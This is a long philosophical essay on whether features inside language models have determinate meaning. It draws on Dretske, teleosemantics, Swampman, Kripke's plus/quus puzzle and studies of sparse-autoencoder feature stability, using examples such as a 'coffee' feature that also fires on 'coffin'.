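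Defenders of a constant rule still have to say what counts as the same state in another context. Chalmers reports Ned Block's version of this problem. If only the form of the word has to stay the same, then "water" refers to steel in any context where people use the word for steel. If its referent has to stay the same, it refers to H2O everywhere, and the rule is trivial. If its narrow content has to stay the same, the definition is circular, because the rule was supposed to define narrow content.

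Another option, for networks, is to hold all the weights fixed. That makes duplicates easy to identify, but it raises another of Block's objections. White required the thinker in the other context to be a functional duplicate of the original. Block replied that no two people who differ in any way could then share a narrow content, and that every new belief would change all of a person's narrow contents. Likewise, training a model on one more fact about Paris would give "coffee" a new character. A defender could hold only the relevant weights fixed, but would then have to say which weights are relevant to "coffee".

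Fodor raised a different worry about his own proposal, which treated narrow content as a function from contexts to wide contents. Such a function gives something true or false only when a context is supplied, so it is at best potential content, and he later gave up the idea for this reason. Chalmers answers that the diagonal itself has truth conditions. When Oscar thinks "there is water in my pool", the thought is true if the pool contains the liquid that fills the lakes around him, and the same condition applies to Twin Oscar. Because the diagonal depends on what the thinker should conclude about a supposed context, Chalmers also doesn't need to find the same thought in other contexts, so he avoids Block's question about what has to stay the same there.

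This answer is harder to give for a network, because something has to serve as the thinker's judgment. Researchers could describe strange surroundings in a prompt and see what the model writes about "water". Its training data probably included a good deal about Twin Earth, so invented words would make a fairer test. But Chalmers defines the diagonal by what ideal reasoning would justify, while this test records only the model's output. Treating its sentences as judgments assumes that it has states with content, which is the point in dispute. The approach is controversial even for people. Stalnaker criticizes the internalist view of thought that he believes it requires.

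The defenders' best reply may be that the triviality objection applies to people too. Oscar's brain also turns inputs into internal states by some function, and many other functions would assign silly contents to those states. Yet few people would conclude that Oscar's thoughts aren't about anything. Something must supply step $C$ for a brain, and if a network has the same thing, its rule isn't trivial either.

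## Whether a reliable regularity is already a meaning

The number of rings in a tree stump depends on the tree's age, so a forester can count them to learn how old the tree was. But the rings can't be wrong about the tree's age. If an 80-year-old tree grew no ring in one very dry year, a forester who counts 79 rings and concludes that the tree was 79 is the one who makes the mistake.

Premise 3 of the argument from constancy is that a state that stays constant across prompts has content. A feature that fires on mentions of coffee carries information about them, much as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. To have content, the feature would also have to be capable of error, such as representing something as coffee when it isn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat this capacity for error as part of being a representation.

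### Information cannot be false

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information strictly. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes this certain. If the tank is empty, a gauge that reads "half full" doesn't carry false information about the petrol. It carries none, since for Dretske false information is no more information than a decoy duck is a duck.

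Dretske requires certainty rather than 90% probability partly because a perfect copy of a signal should carry everything the original did. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely. The information about A can then be lost even though every link met the 90% standard.

A language model is at the end of a long chain of this kind. People drink coffee, some of them write about it, and some of that text ends up in a prompt. But people also write about coffee in novels, or when they have run out of it, so an active coffee feature is poor evidence that coffee is present. At best, it carries the information that the text mentions coffee. If the feature fires even once on "coffin", it no longer carries that information, because the probability that the text mentions coffee when the feature fires is now slightly below 1. It still carries the information that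 the text mentions coffee or a coffin, which is true in both cases. Some description of a feature's triggers will make every firing correct, however oddly the feature behaves.

Feser (2010) uses a faulty doorbell to explain Dretske's later paper "Misrepresentation". When a short circuit rings the bell and nobody is outside, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. We can therefore say that the bell is wrong, but we gave it that function. Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and thought that learning could supply them. In the *Précis*, the content of a belief is the kind of information that a structure in the brain developed, during learning, to carry. A belief is false when the structure later fails to carry that information.

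### One firing on "coffin"

Ronge and colleagues found a feature that fires on "coffin", probably because it responds to the letters "coff". Suppose another feature fires on 10,000 passages of a model's training text, and 9,999 of them mention coffee while one mentions a coffin. Whether the firing on the coffin passage is an error depends on what a theory of meaning adds to covariation.

To decide whether the feature's firing on a coffin is an error, we could also look at how later layers use it. If they respond by making "mug" and "roast" more likely, the model is handling a coffin as if it were coffee, which seems to be an error. If they use the feature only to help with spelling, it is working normally. But a description of how the layers use the feature doesn't establish how they ought to use it. Someone could insist that its use is to promote "mug" in texts about coffee and in this one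 text about a coffin, in which case the firing would not be an error.

Teleosemantics is an attempt to derive the "ought" from function. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. Their 2023 example is a type of neuron in the visual cortex that detects edges. Such a neuron misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge, because natural selection kept these neurons for detecting edges.

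Training a language model works rather differently from natural selection, but it can also favour a state for a reason. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose our feature lowers the loss by 0.5 on each coffee passage and raises it by 2 on the coffin passage. Its total effect is

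$$9{,}999 \times (-0.5) + 1 \times 2 = -4{,}997.5$$

Training would tend to keep this feature because of what it does in the coffee passages. The firing on "coffin" is a side effect too rare to matter, so on this theory it is an error. If the firing had lowered the loss there too, perhaps because the model was completing an alphabetical list, it could have been part of what training kept the feature for. (In practice nobody gets such a tidy account, because a feature's effects change as the rest of the network learns.)

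*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) describes a more demanding kind of representation. How the system later uses such a state must depend on what the state is about, not only on its position in a statistical space. Its failures must also count as failures within the system's own organization, not just to an observer. The sum above doesn't show this, because the loss is measured outside the network and plays no part after training. A model that discounted the coffee feature at later positions, once the text had mentioned a hearse, would come closer to meeting Wu's condition, though a sceptic could still call the discounting one more regularity.

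| What the theory adds to covariation | The firing on "coffin" is an error if | It is part of the pattern if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Always |
| Use by later layers | They handle the coffin as coffee | They use the feature for spelling |
| A function from training | Training kept the feature for its work on coffee, despite this case | Its work on "coffin" was also a reason for keeping it |
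| Correction within the model | Later processing treats the firing as a failure | Nothing in the model treats it as a failure |

The feature fires equally reliably in every row. The rows differ in how the rest of the model uses the feature or why training kept it, so we can't tell from constancy alone whether the firing is a mistake.

### White paper and black coal

The best case for treating constancy as a mark of representation comes from Burge's work on perception. According to the review of his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge's main concern is the difference between perception and the "mere" registration of information by the senses. Schwarz, summarising the book, describes constancies for properties such as shape, colour and distance as ways of abstracting from accidental features of sensory stimulation.

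Lightness is a good example. Suppose a sheet of paper reflects 80% of the light that falls on it and a lump of coal reflects 4%. Indoors, where 100 units of light fall on the paper, it sends 80 to your eye. Outdoors, where 10,000 units fall on the coal, it sends 400. A light meter gives the coal the higher reading, but you see white paper and black coal. To get this right, the visual system has to do something equivalent to dividing the light that reaches the eye by an estimate of the light falling on the surface:

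$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \frac{400}{10{,}000} = 0.04$$

If the coal is in a dim room with a hidden spotlight on it, the visual system might estimate the light at 500 units when it is really 10,000. The result is then 400/500, or 0.8, and the coal looks as white as the paper. The light meter's reading is still correct, because it measures only the light that reaches it. The visual system can be wrong because its response depends on an estimate of the surface, which may not match the real surface.

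The same process therefore produces both the constancy and the possibility of error, and we can see this without appealing to evolution or training. If something similar happens in a language model, premise 3 is much more plausible than the coffin case suggests. Adams and Maher's objection about shivering still applies, but a feature that worked like lightness perception would at least differ from a tree ring.

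### What stays the same behind the wording

The closest parallel in a language model may be the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active on the name "bar" when the prompt defines "bar" as adding two numbers. Like perceived lightness, its activity depends on two things together, here the name and its definition elsewhere in the prompt. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to more than surface form, since it is active on both a Korean sentence about the bridge and a photograph of it.

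Beckmann and Queloz borrow the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "same-tracking" for this ability to recognize one thing under different descriptions. They regard it as a basic form of conceptual understanding, because training shapes features by how they help prediction. If telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge never improved a prediction, the model would never learn to do it, so its groupings aren't arbitrary. This is a good reason to think features are useful to the model. However, the argument relies on use and training as well as on constancy, and it supports a fairly modest claim. Beckmann and Queloz say features are functionally analogous to human concepts in relevant respects, and they expect some features to match no human concept.

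Constancy across languages also differs from constancy in vision. According to Schwarz, Burge requires a suitable causal relation between the organism and the object in addition to the constancies. When you walk around a table, the table causes all the images on your retina. The bridge also helped to cause the Korean and Greek sentences, through the people who wrote about it. But a feature for unicorns could span Korean and Greek just as well, and no unicorn caused those texts. Constancy across languages requires texts that share a subject, whether or not the subject exists. People have a concept of unicorns too, so this doesn't show that the feature lacks content, only that this kind of constancy can't be what connects a feature to something in the world.

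Adding pictures to the training data doesn't settle the question either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's states would link the word "coffee" to the smell, the taste and the movement of lifting a cup, but its training would still involve only recordings. They conclude that connecting words to sensory data doesn't by itself connect either to the world.

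Kelly points out in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that training on text preserves the text's statistical structure but loses the ties between particular statements and the evidence for them. If someone painted the Golden Gate Bridge blue tonight, a person standing in front of it in the morning would see the change, but a model that received no new text would go on linking the bridge with orange. Someone in Lima who hadn't heard the news would also go on linking it with orange, and their thoughts would still be about the bridge.

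### What training selects for

The coffin example assumed that training can give a feature the function of marking coffee. But the sum included only the loss on passages of text, so the function might be to mark passages that continue the way coffee passages do. The philosopher Patrick Butlin raised this kind of doubt in 2021. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), his reasoning is that predicting the next token is a task within language, so it is hard to see how it could give a model functions directed at things outside language.

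Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that people also get many of their concepts from other people's words. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because what we have heard and read goes back to people who have. A language model could be connected to uranium in the same way, through the text it learned from.

This answer covers the informational link but not the function. For the function, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Human raters rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and training then favours the kinds of answer they ranked highly. Suppose the coffee feature helps the model say correctly which plant coffee comes from, and fine-tuning preserves the feature for that reason. Its function then depends on facts about coffee, and it fails by a standard outside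 the text if it leads the model to a false answer.

In the 2026 post they add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board, because the board determines which moves are legal. Coffee constrains what people write about it much less tightly. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, is more generous, holding that both plain language models and chatbots have states that refer.

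The appeal to fine-tuning has its own difficulties. Raters usually compare an answer with what they believe or can look up, so training will also reward a mistake they share. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, asks how the model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature and that engineers also adjust until it behaves successfully. A teleosemanticist could accept that the controller has a very simple representation of the oven's temperature, but many people would take this as a reason to think that representation requires more than a history of adjustment.

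Even if the account is right, it doesn't help premise 3 much. Fine-tuning could change how later layers use the coffee feature without changing its direction or what triggers it. The feature would be equally constant before and after fine-tuning, but only the fine-tuned version would clearly be about coffee.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also ask for more than a reliable correlation. They criticize the strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models converge because they all represent one reality. They argue that showing two models arrange their inputs similarly doesn't establish what either represents. To establish that, researchers would have to identify the states that have content, and find out how later parts of the network use them and how they contribute to success and failure. Landau and Keren think such work could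 succeed, and allow that learning can supply the relevant functions. Wu is less hopeful, and argues that a theory like Dretske's already assumes a system organized to use an indicator, so it doesn't explain the first step from indicating to representing.

Some doubts come from within interpretability research. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which does the same job on every run but needn't correspond to anything in the input or the output. This example suggests that a strong view of features might be wrong, namely that each direction a model uses stands for something simple that a person could name without looking at the rest of the network. Daniel Dennett made a related point about tacit knowledge. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without any state that stands for the rule about knights, because the rule is implicit in how the whole program works.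 So a constant state may have a function without being about anything, and a model may have knowledge that no single state represents. Neither possibility counts against the bridge feature in particular, but both are reasons not to infer that a state has content just because it stays constant.

### The same weights by accident

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" talks and acts like Davidson but has never learned anything.

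Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random bits that happen to match the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. With about 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is roughly 1 in $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, but it is possible. The accidental network would compute the same activations as the real Llama for every prompt, so it would have the same invariances. If Llama has a coffee feature that fires on "coffin" in one prompt, the accidental network has a coffee feature that fires there too.

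But training never kept this copy of the feature, so on a theory that derives functions from history, its firing on "coffin" is not an error, and its firing on "coffee" is not correct either. On such a theory, the weights alone therefore don't fix a content. The networks on Earth and Twin Earth differed only in their surroundings, but the trained network and the accidental one can run on the same computer. An ordinary download of Llama differs from the accidental file because its numbers were copied from those that training produced.

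The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a parallel for how two identical files could differ in this way. A photograph of Judy is not a photograph of her identical twin Trudy, because Judy was the one involved in producing it, although nobody could tell this from the picture. A chance pattern of pixels that looked the same would not be a photograph of either twin.

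Many philosophers find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts, and so reject theories that require a history. Millikan replies that members of a scientific kind are alike for a reason. Real thinkers are alike because they share a history, while Swampman resembles them by coincidence, so our intuitions about him are little evidence about representation as science studies it.

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts that Swampman may not be an example of a representing system, but uses him to test whether scientific explanations depend on a history of selection. If Davidson were sent to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists didn't know which they had, both teams would explain memory and navigation with the same models, and their predictions would be equally good. Richmond concludes that these explanations don't depend on a history of selection,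 so if science defines representation by its role in them, history shouldn't be part of the definition. The argument covers only explanations of how a system does things, since history obviously matters to how it came to do them.

The argument is, if anything, more convincing for networks. Two interpretability teams could remove features, steer with them and swap them in both files, and they would get the same results every time, because none of these experiments depends on where the weights came from.

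The teams could also agree that the firing on "coffin" was a mistake if they took the network's task to be writing sensible continuations, since the firing made it write about mugs at a funeral. Richmond allows for this, because researchers can describe success without mentioning selection. But a team interested in spelling could choose a task on which the same firing might be a success. Those who deny that content depends on history can say that identical networks in identical surroundings have identical contents. They still need something other than a researcher's choice of task to make a firing an error, and the constancy of the feature doesn't provide it.

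Landau and Keren describe Nicholas Shea's intermediate position, that a new Swampman has no settled contents but acquires them by learning from feedback. The accidental network's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it could answer questions for years without learning in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest one exception. A prompt might pair colour words with codes for screen colours, such as "red" with (255, 0, 0), and then ask for the code for another colour. The correct answer depends on what the colours are really like. They think that learning from such examples can give a model a temporary function directed at the world. If so, even the accidental network could have states with content for the length of one prompt, but the prompt would supply part of what gives them that content.

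## Whether constancy can single out one meaning

According to premise 4 of the argument from constancy, a state's constancy rules out rival contents. We can test this on favourable terms by assuming that the states do have content and imagining a coffee feature better than any that researchers have found, which fires on every passage about coffee and on nothing else. Would that pattern show that the feature stands for coffee?

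### Rivals with the same record

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who visits speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The word seems to mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "rabbit stage" (a brief stretch of a rabbit's life). All three are present whenever a rabbit is, so watching more rabbits won't help the linguist choose between them. According to *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014), Quine worried less about the number of candidate meanings than about some of them always applying in the same situations as the right one. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses the example to ask whether English words mean the same thing when ChatGPT uses them as when people do.

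The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might likewise stand for the bridge or for undetached bridge parts, since every picture that shows one shows the other. If two interpretations apply to exactly the same inputs, the feature has the same specificity and sensitivity for both, however it behaves. Testing it in a seventh language would therefore support both interpretations equally.

Language models raise a more serious rival interpretation than undetached bridge parts. A text-only model encounters coffee only as text, so a feature could stand for the drink or for the word "coffee". A feature for the English word should not activate on "Kaffee" or "what the espresso machine makes", so if it does, we can rule out the English word. But the feature could still stand for the category "any expression that people use for coffee". No prompt can separate that from the drink, because a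 prompt can't mention coffee without using an expression for it. Studying the feature's effects doesn't help much either, since every prediction about coffee has a counterpart about which expressions go together.

Constancy rules out some rival meanings. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers fit equally well with the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. A picture of a cat with folded ears could separate the two rules, so the uncertainty about which one the network follows comes from a narrow set of pictures. Similarly, the bridge feature's activity in six languages rules out any single spelling as its meaning. Premise 4 is true only of rivals that make a difference to some prompt.

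### Coffee, or coffee and coffins

Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem arises when a rival meaning counts apparent mistakes as correct. If a thought means whatever reliably causes it, and cows on dark nights reliably cause people to think "horse", then the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night" and nobody has made an error. The feature that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" raises the same problem, since the content "coffee or coffin" would make every firing correct. Constancy supports the wrong answer here, because the more reliably the feature fires on "coffin", the better "coffee or coffin" fits.

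Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on the correct cases. If horses stopped causing "horse" thoughts, cows would stop causing them too, but horses would go on causing them even if cows stopped. To apply this test to a network, researchers would have to change the weights so that the feature stopped responding to coffee, and then see whether it also stopped responding to coffins. A feature that responds to the letters "coff" would probably fail, because both responses depend on the letters and neither depends on the other. Since the test compares different sets of weights, a state's constancy across prompts under one set can't show whether it passes.

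### Plus and quus

The most radical version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added any number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

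Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic grants that your memory is perfect and your arithmetic is sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking what makes it a fact that you meant plus, not how you know that you did.

An obvious candidate is your disposition to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two difficulties. One is that dispositions can include errors. If Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, Smith's dispositions fit a strange function that gives 28 for that sum. The other is that dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, and a version of quus could differ from plus only for those numbers.

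The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond what will ever happen. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would never survive the journey. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be there without changing its nature, while a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add those enormous numbers.

A network's weights can rule out some versions of quus that a person's past usage leaves open. The weights determine an answer to 68 + 57 even if nobody has ever typed it, so a researcher can run the model and exclude a version that differs from plus there. But a model can process only a limited amount of text. If the limit is 100,000 tokens with three digits in each, two numbers of 200,000 digits won't fit. A version of quus that differs from plus only for such numbers is consistent with every output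 the weights could produce.

### What a machine is supposed to do

Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out Kripke's argument about machines from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. The argument is against functionalism, the view that mental states are like steps in a program that different hardware could run. If a brain can multiply by running a program, something must make that program one for multiplication.

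The program can't give the right product for every pair of numbers, because a machine with limited storage can't do that, although it can add numbers of any length if it reads them digit by digit. An ideal program with unlimited storage could multiply every pair, but every physical machine runs it imperfectly and eventually breaks down. So the machine's actual outputs also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise.

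To say that the machine would give the product if it didn't malfunction, we must already assume that it is supposed to multiply. A malfunction is a failure to do what the machine is supposed to do, and the physical facts don't determine what that is. The same event can be a malfunction if the machine is running one program and correct operation if it is running another. The designers' intentions settle which program a pocket calculator is running, but nothing would settle it for an identical object that fell from the sky.

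Engineers wrote code that specifies which numbers to multiply and add, so if a chip returns a wrong product, they can call it a fault. But their intentions for the weights mostly concern these operations. Nobody decided that a certain direction should stand for coffee, or that certain attention heads should do arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 36 + 59 right but garbles sums of 40-digit numbers. We could describe it as an adder that makes mistakes, or as a device that adds numbers of up to 39 digits, does something else with longer ones, and makes no mistakes. The weights fit both descriptions, since they produce both the correct sums and the garbled ones. A company may well want its chatbot to add properly, which could make the garbled sums errors, but then it is the company's intention that rules out the second description.

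### Turning the challenge into a test

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to how researchers evaluate language models. A high score on new examples still covers only finitely many cases, so it doesn't show that a model has learned the general rule. They propose testing whether models can state a rule and keep applying it as the cases grow.

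One test used 214 pairs of school word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, $(a - b - c)d$, and then use its own formula on a second problem, about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their formulas. With much larger quantities, the scores through the formula fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Qwen3-32B had written 191 correct formulas, and it applied 181 of them correctly at the original scale but only 90 with the largest quantities.

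In another test, the prompt gave a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right, and the models had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with correct steps. At 35 digits, it got 39% of the sums right. Barman and colleagues examined models on plain addition and found that they were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training data, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often let the models handle longer numbers before accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse.

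The 24 out of 90 is the most relevant result for premise 4, because it shows that a model can keep giving the right sums without carrying out the rule in the prompt. The collapse on longer numbers is harder to interpret. Most people would also make mistakes with 35-digit numbers, and we would say that they meant addition and slipped. Barman and colleagues expect someone who follows a rule to get worse gradually, which seems a sensible rule of thumb. But it is a judgement about which failures count as slips, and Kripke's point was that the physical facts don't settle this. Passing wouldn't settle it either, since a model that handled a million digits would still fit a quus that starts later. (The ten models in the main tests have at most 70 billion weights, and stronger ones may well last longer.)

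### Same probabilities, different vectors

A model's probabilities don't determine the vectors that produce them. An invertible matrix $A$ can multiply every token's unembedding vector $\gamma$ without changing any probability, as long as $A^{-\top}$ multiplies every prompt vector $\lambda$. The causal inner product was a response to this. Such a matrix can also change which words' vectors are closest to each other. The two toy models below have a vocabulary of three tokens. The second comes from the first by multiplying the first entry of every token vector by 4 and dividing the first entry of every prompt vector by 4.

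| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| "tea" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "coffin" | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| After "They brewed a pot of" | (−4, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| After "The undertaker closed the" | (4, −2) | (1, −2) |
| Cosine of "coffee" and "tea" | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Cosine of "coffee" and "coffin" | 0.45 | 0.89 |

After the first prompt, both models give "coffee", "tea" and "coffin" scores of 2, 3 and −4, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 27%, 73% and 0.1%. After the second, both give scores of 0, −2 and 4, so "coffin" gets about 98%. No user could tell from a conversation which model they were talking to, yet the nearest neighbour of "coffee" is "tea" in one model and "coffin" in the other.

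This example is a problem for the view that a word's neighbours capture its meaning. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) distinguish changes in the absolute positions of word vectors from changes in their relative distances, and argue that only relative distances matter for communication. Rotating the whole space would change only the positions. The matrix in the example also changes the relative distances, yet the model writes exactly the same text. Someone who holds the relational view would have to say that "coffee" means different things in the two models, or that neighbours at the last layer aren't the ones that capture its meaning.

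Some properties do survive the change. Take any text $s$ and add a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if a single matrix $B$ and a single vector $b$ turn the vector before the question into the one after it, whatever the text:

$$\lambda(s, q) = B\,\lambda(s) + b$$

In the second model, where $\lambda' = A^{-\top}\lambda$, this becomes

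$$\lambda'(s, q) = \big(A^{-\top} B A^{\top}\big)\,\lambda'(s) + A^{-\top} b$$

The matrix in brackets differs from $B$, but it is still the same for every text. So if a linear probe can predict the answer from the vector before the question in the first model, a linear probe can also do so in the second.

Earlier researchers had shown that the vectors of two models with the same output distribution can differ only by an invertible matrix if they have the same number of dimensions and span the whole space (for token vectors, the differences between them must span it). In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result without either requirement. Parts of a vector that never affect any probability can then differ almost arbitrarily between models. But if a model represents a question linearly using only the parts that do affect the probabilities, every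 model with the same output distribution also represents it linearly.

The theorem applies only to models that share a vocabulary and give exactly the same probabilities for every text, which separately trained models don't do in practice. It also covers only last-layer vectors, and it doesn't depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the difference between the vectors for two strings like "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference for another such pair. So all equivalent models can share a linear property that doesn't stand for anything. If the property does stand for something, the theorem doesn't determine whether that is coffee or expressions for coffee.

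A particular set of weights determines much that the model's behaviour doesn't, including the vectors, their cosines, and the steps from a prompt to an answer. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* also notes that two networks can conform to the same rules through very different mechanisms. Researchers who look inside the cat network may find that it relies on ears and ignores pupils. Marconato and colleagues suggest that architecture or training may favour some equivalent models over others, because researchers often see parallel vectors that identical behaviour alone wouldn't guarantee. So constancy can exclude rival meanings that behaviour leaves open only if it is constancy in the mechanism. That requires some way to tell which parts of the mechanism have contents of their own.

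### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to find those parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find the same features each time. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

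Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features had good labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the matching feature in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features that the model really uses.

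The figures depend heavily on how researchers train the SAEs. The older ReLU type agrees more across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64% of features recurred across three seeds when the SAE used 64 features per token, 56% when it used 128, and 3% when it used 256, where most features hardly ever fired. Training on more data also increases agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, though the SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. They also prove that the features will converge as the data grows, but their proof assumes that the best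 possible dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries.

Why might it not be unique? One dictionary could contain the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another these three:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is never above 0.67, so by the usual threshold of 0.7 the two sets have no features in common.

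Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something like this in real SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Yet the features in the smaller group together spanned much the same subspace from one seed to the next. That subspace is large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so its recurrence is weak evidence about any particular concept.

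The unreliable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions, which got only slightly worse even when the researchers removed four times as many unreliable features as stable ones. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable features. These results support a modest version of premise 1, since many features do not depend on the seed. But a feature from a single SAE can respond to the same thing in every prompt and still be missing from a dictionary trained with a different seed, so constancy across prompts doesn't show that the model treats that feature's direction as a unit. Even a feature that appeared with every seed could stand for either coffee or expressions for coffee.

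### What else could exclude the rivals

In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis proposed that the world helps to settle what people mean. Some properties are more natural than others, in that things which share them really are alike. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On his view, if two meanings fit someone's use of a word equally well, the word has the more natural one. So "plus" means addition rather than quus, and "rabbit" means rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

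Lewis's proposal may be right, but it gives up premise 4, because it relies on naturalness to exclude the rival meanings that constancy doesn't exclude. It also helps less with the rivals that matter most for language models. Coffee is a drink that people make from a particular plant, and expressions for coffee are things that people use for a particular purpose. It isn't obvious which is the more natural kind, especially for a system that has only processed text.

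Plus is simpler than quus, but Kripke argued that this does not determine which one a speaker means. He said that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for one of them to get right, and the sceptic denies that there is such a fact. Simplicity does matter for learning. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* shows that learners who rank possible meanings by plausibility can learn words even with infinitely many candidates, but this explains only how a learner arrives at the meaning a word already has for other people.

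The reply has a more concrete version for networks. A network that computed quus would need a part that detects when a number has reached 57, and researchers who have the weights can look for it. If there is no such part, quus is ruled out, much as the pupils rule would be if the cat network did not respond to pupils. This test doesn't work against a rival that differs from plus only where the network breaks down, because a network needs no extra part to break down.

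Defenders could also reply, as they did to the charge that rules are easy to find, that people are in the same position. Kripke's argument about machines applies to brains as well, and Burgess stresses that nobody designed the brain and told us which program it should run. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". This suggests a weaker conclusion for the argument from constancy, that weights fix meanings as determinate as ours. That would hold only if networks have whatever makes our meanings that determinate.

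In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, whether someone uses a word correctly depends on other people. We say that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours often enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes from this that no fact about an isolated system is enough to make one continuation correct. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that even a word's standing meaning depends on conventions and speakers' intentions. If either is right, neither a model's weights nor a brain can fix meanings by itself.

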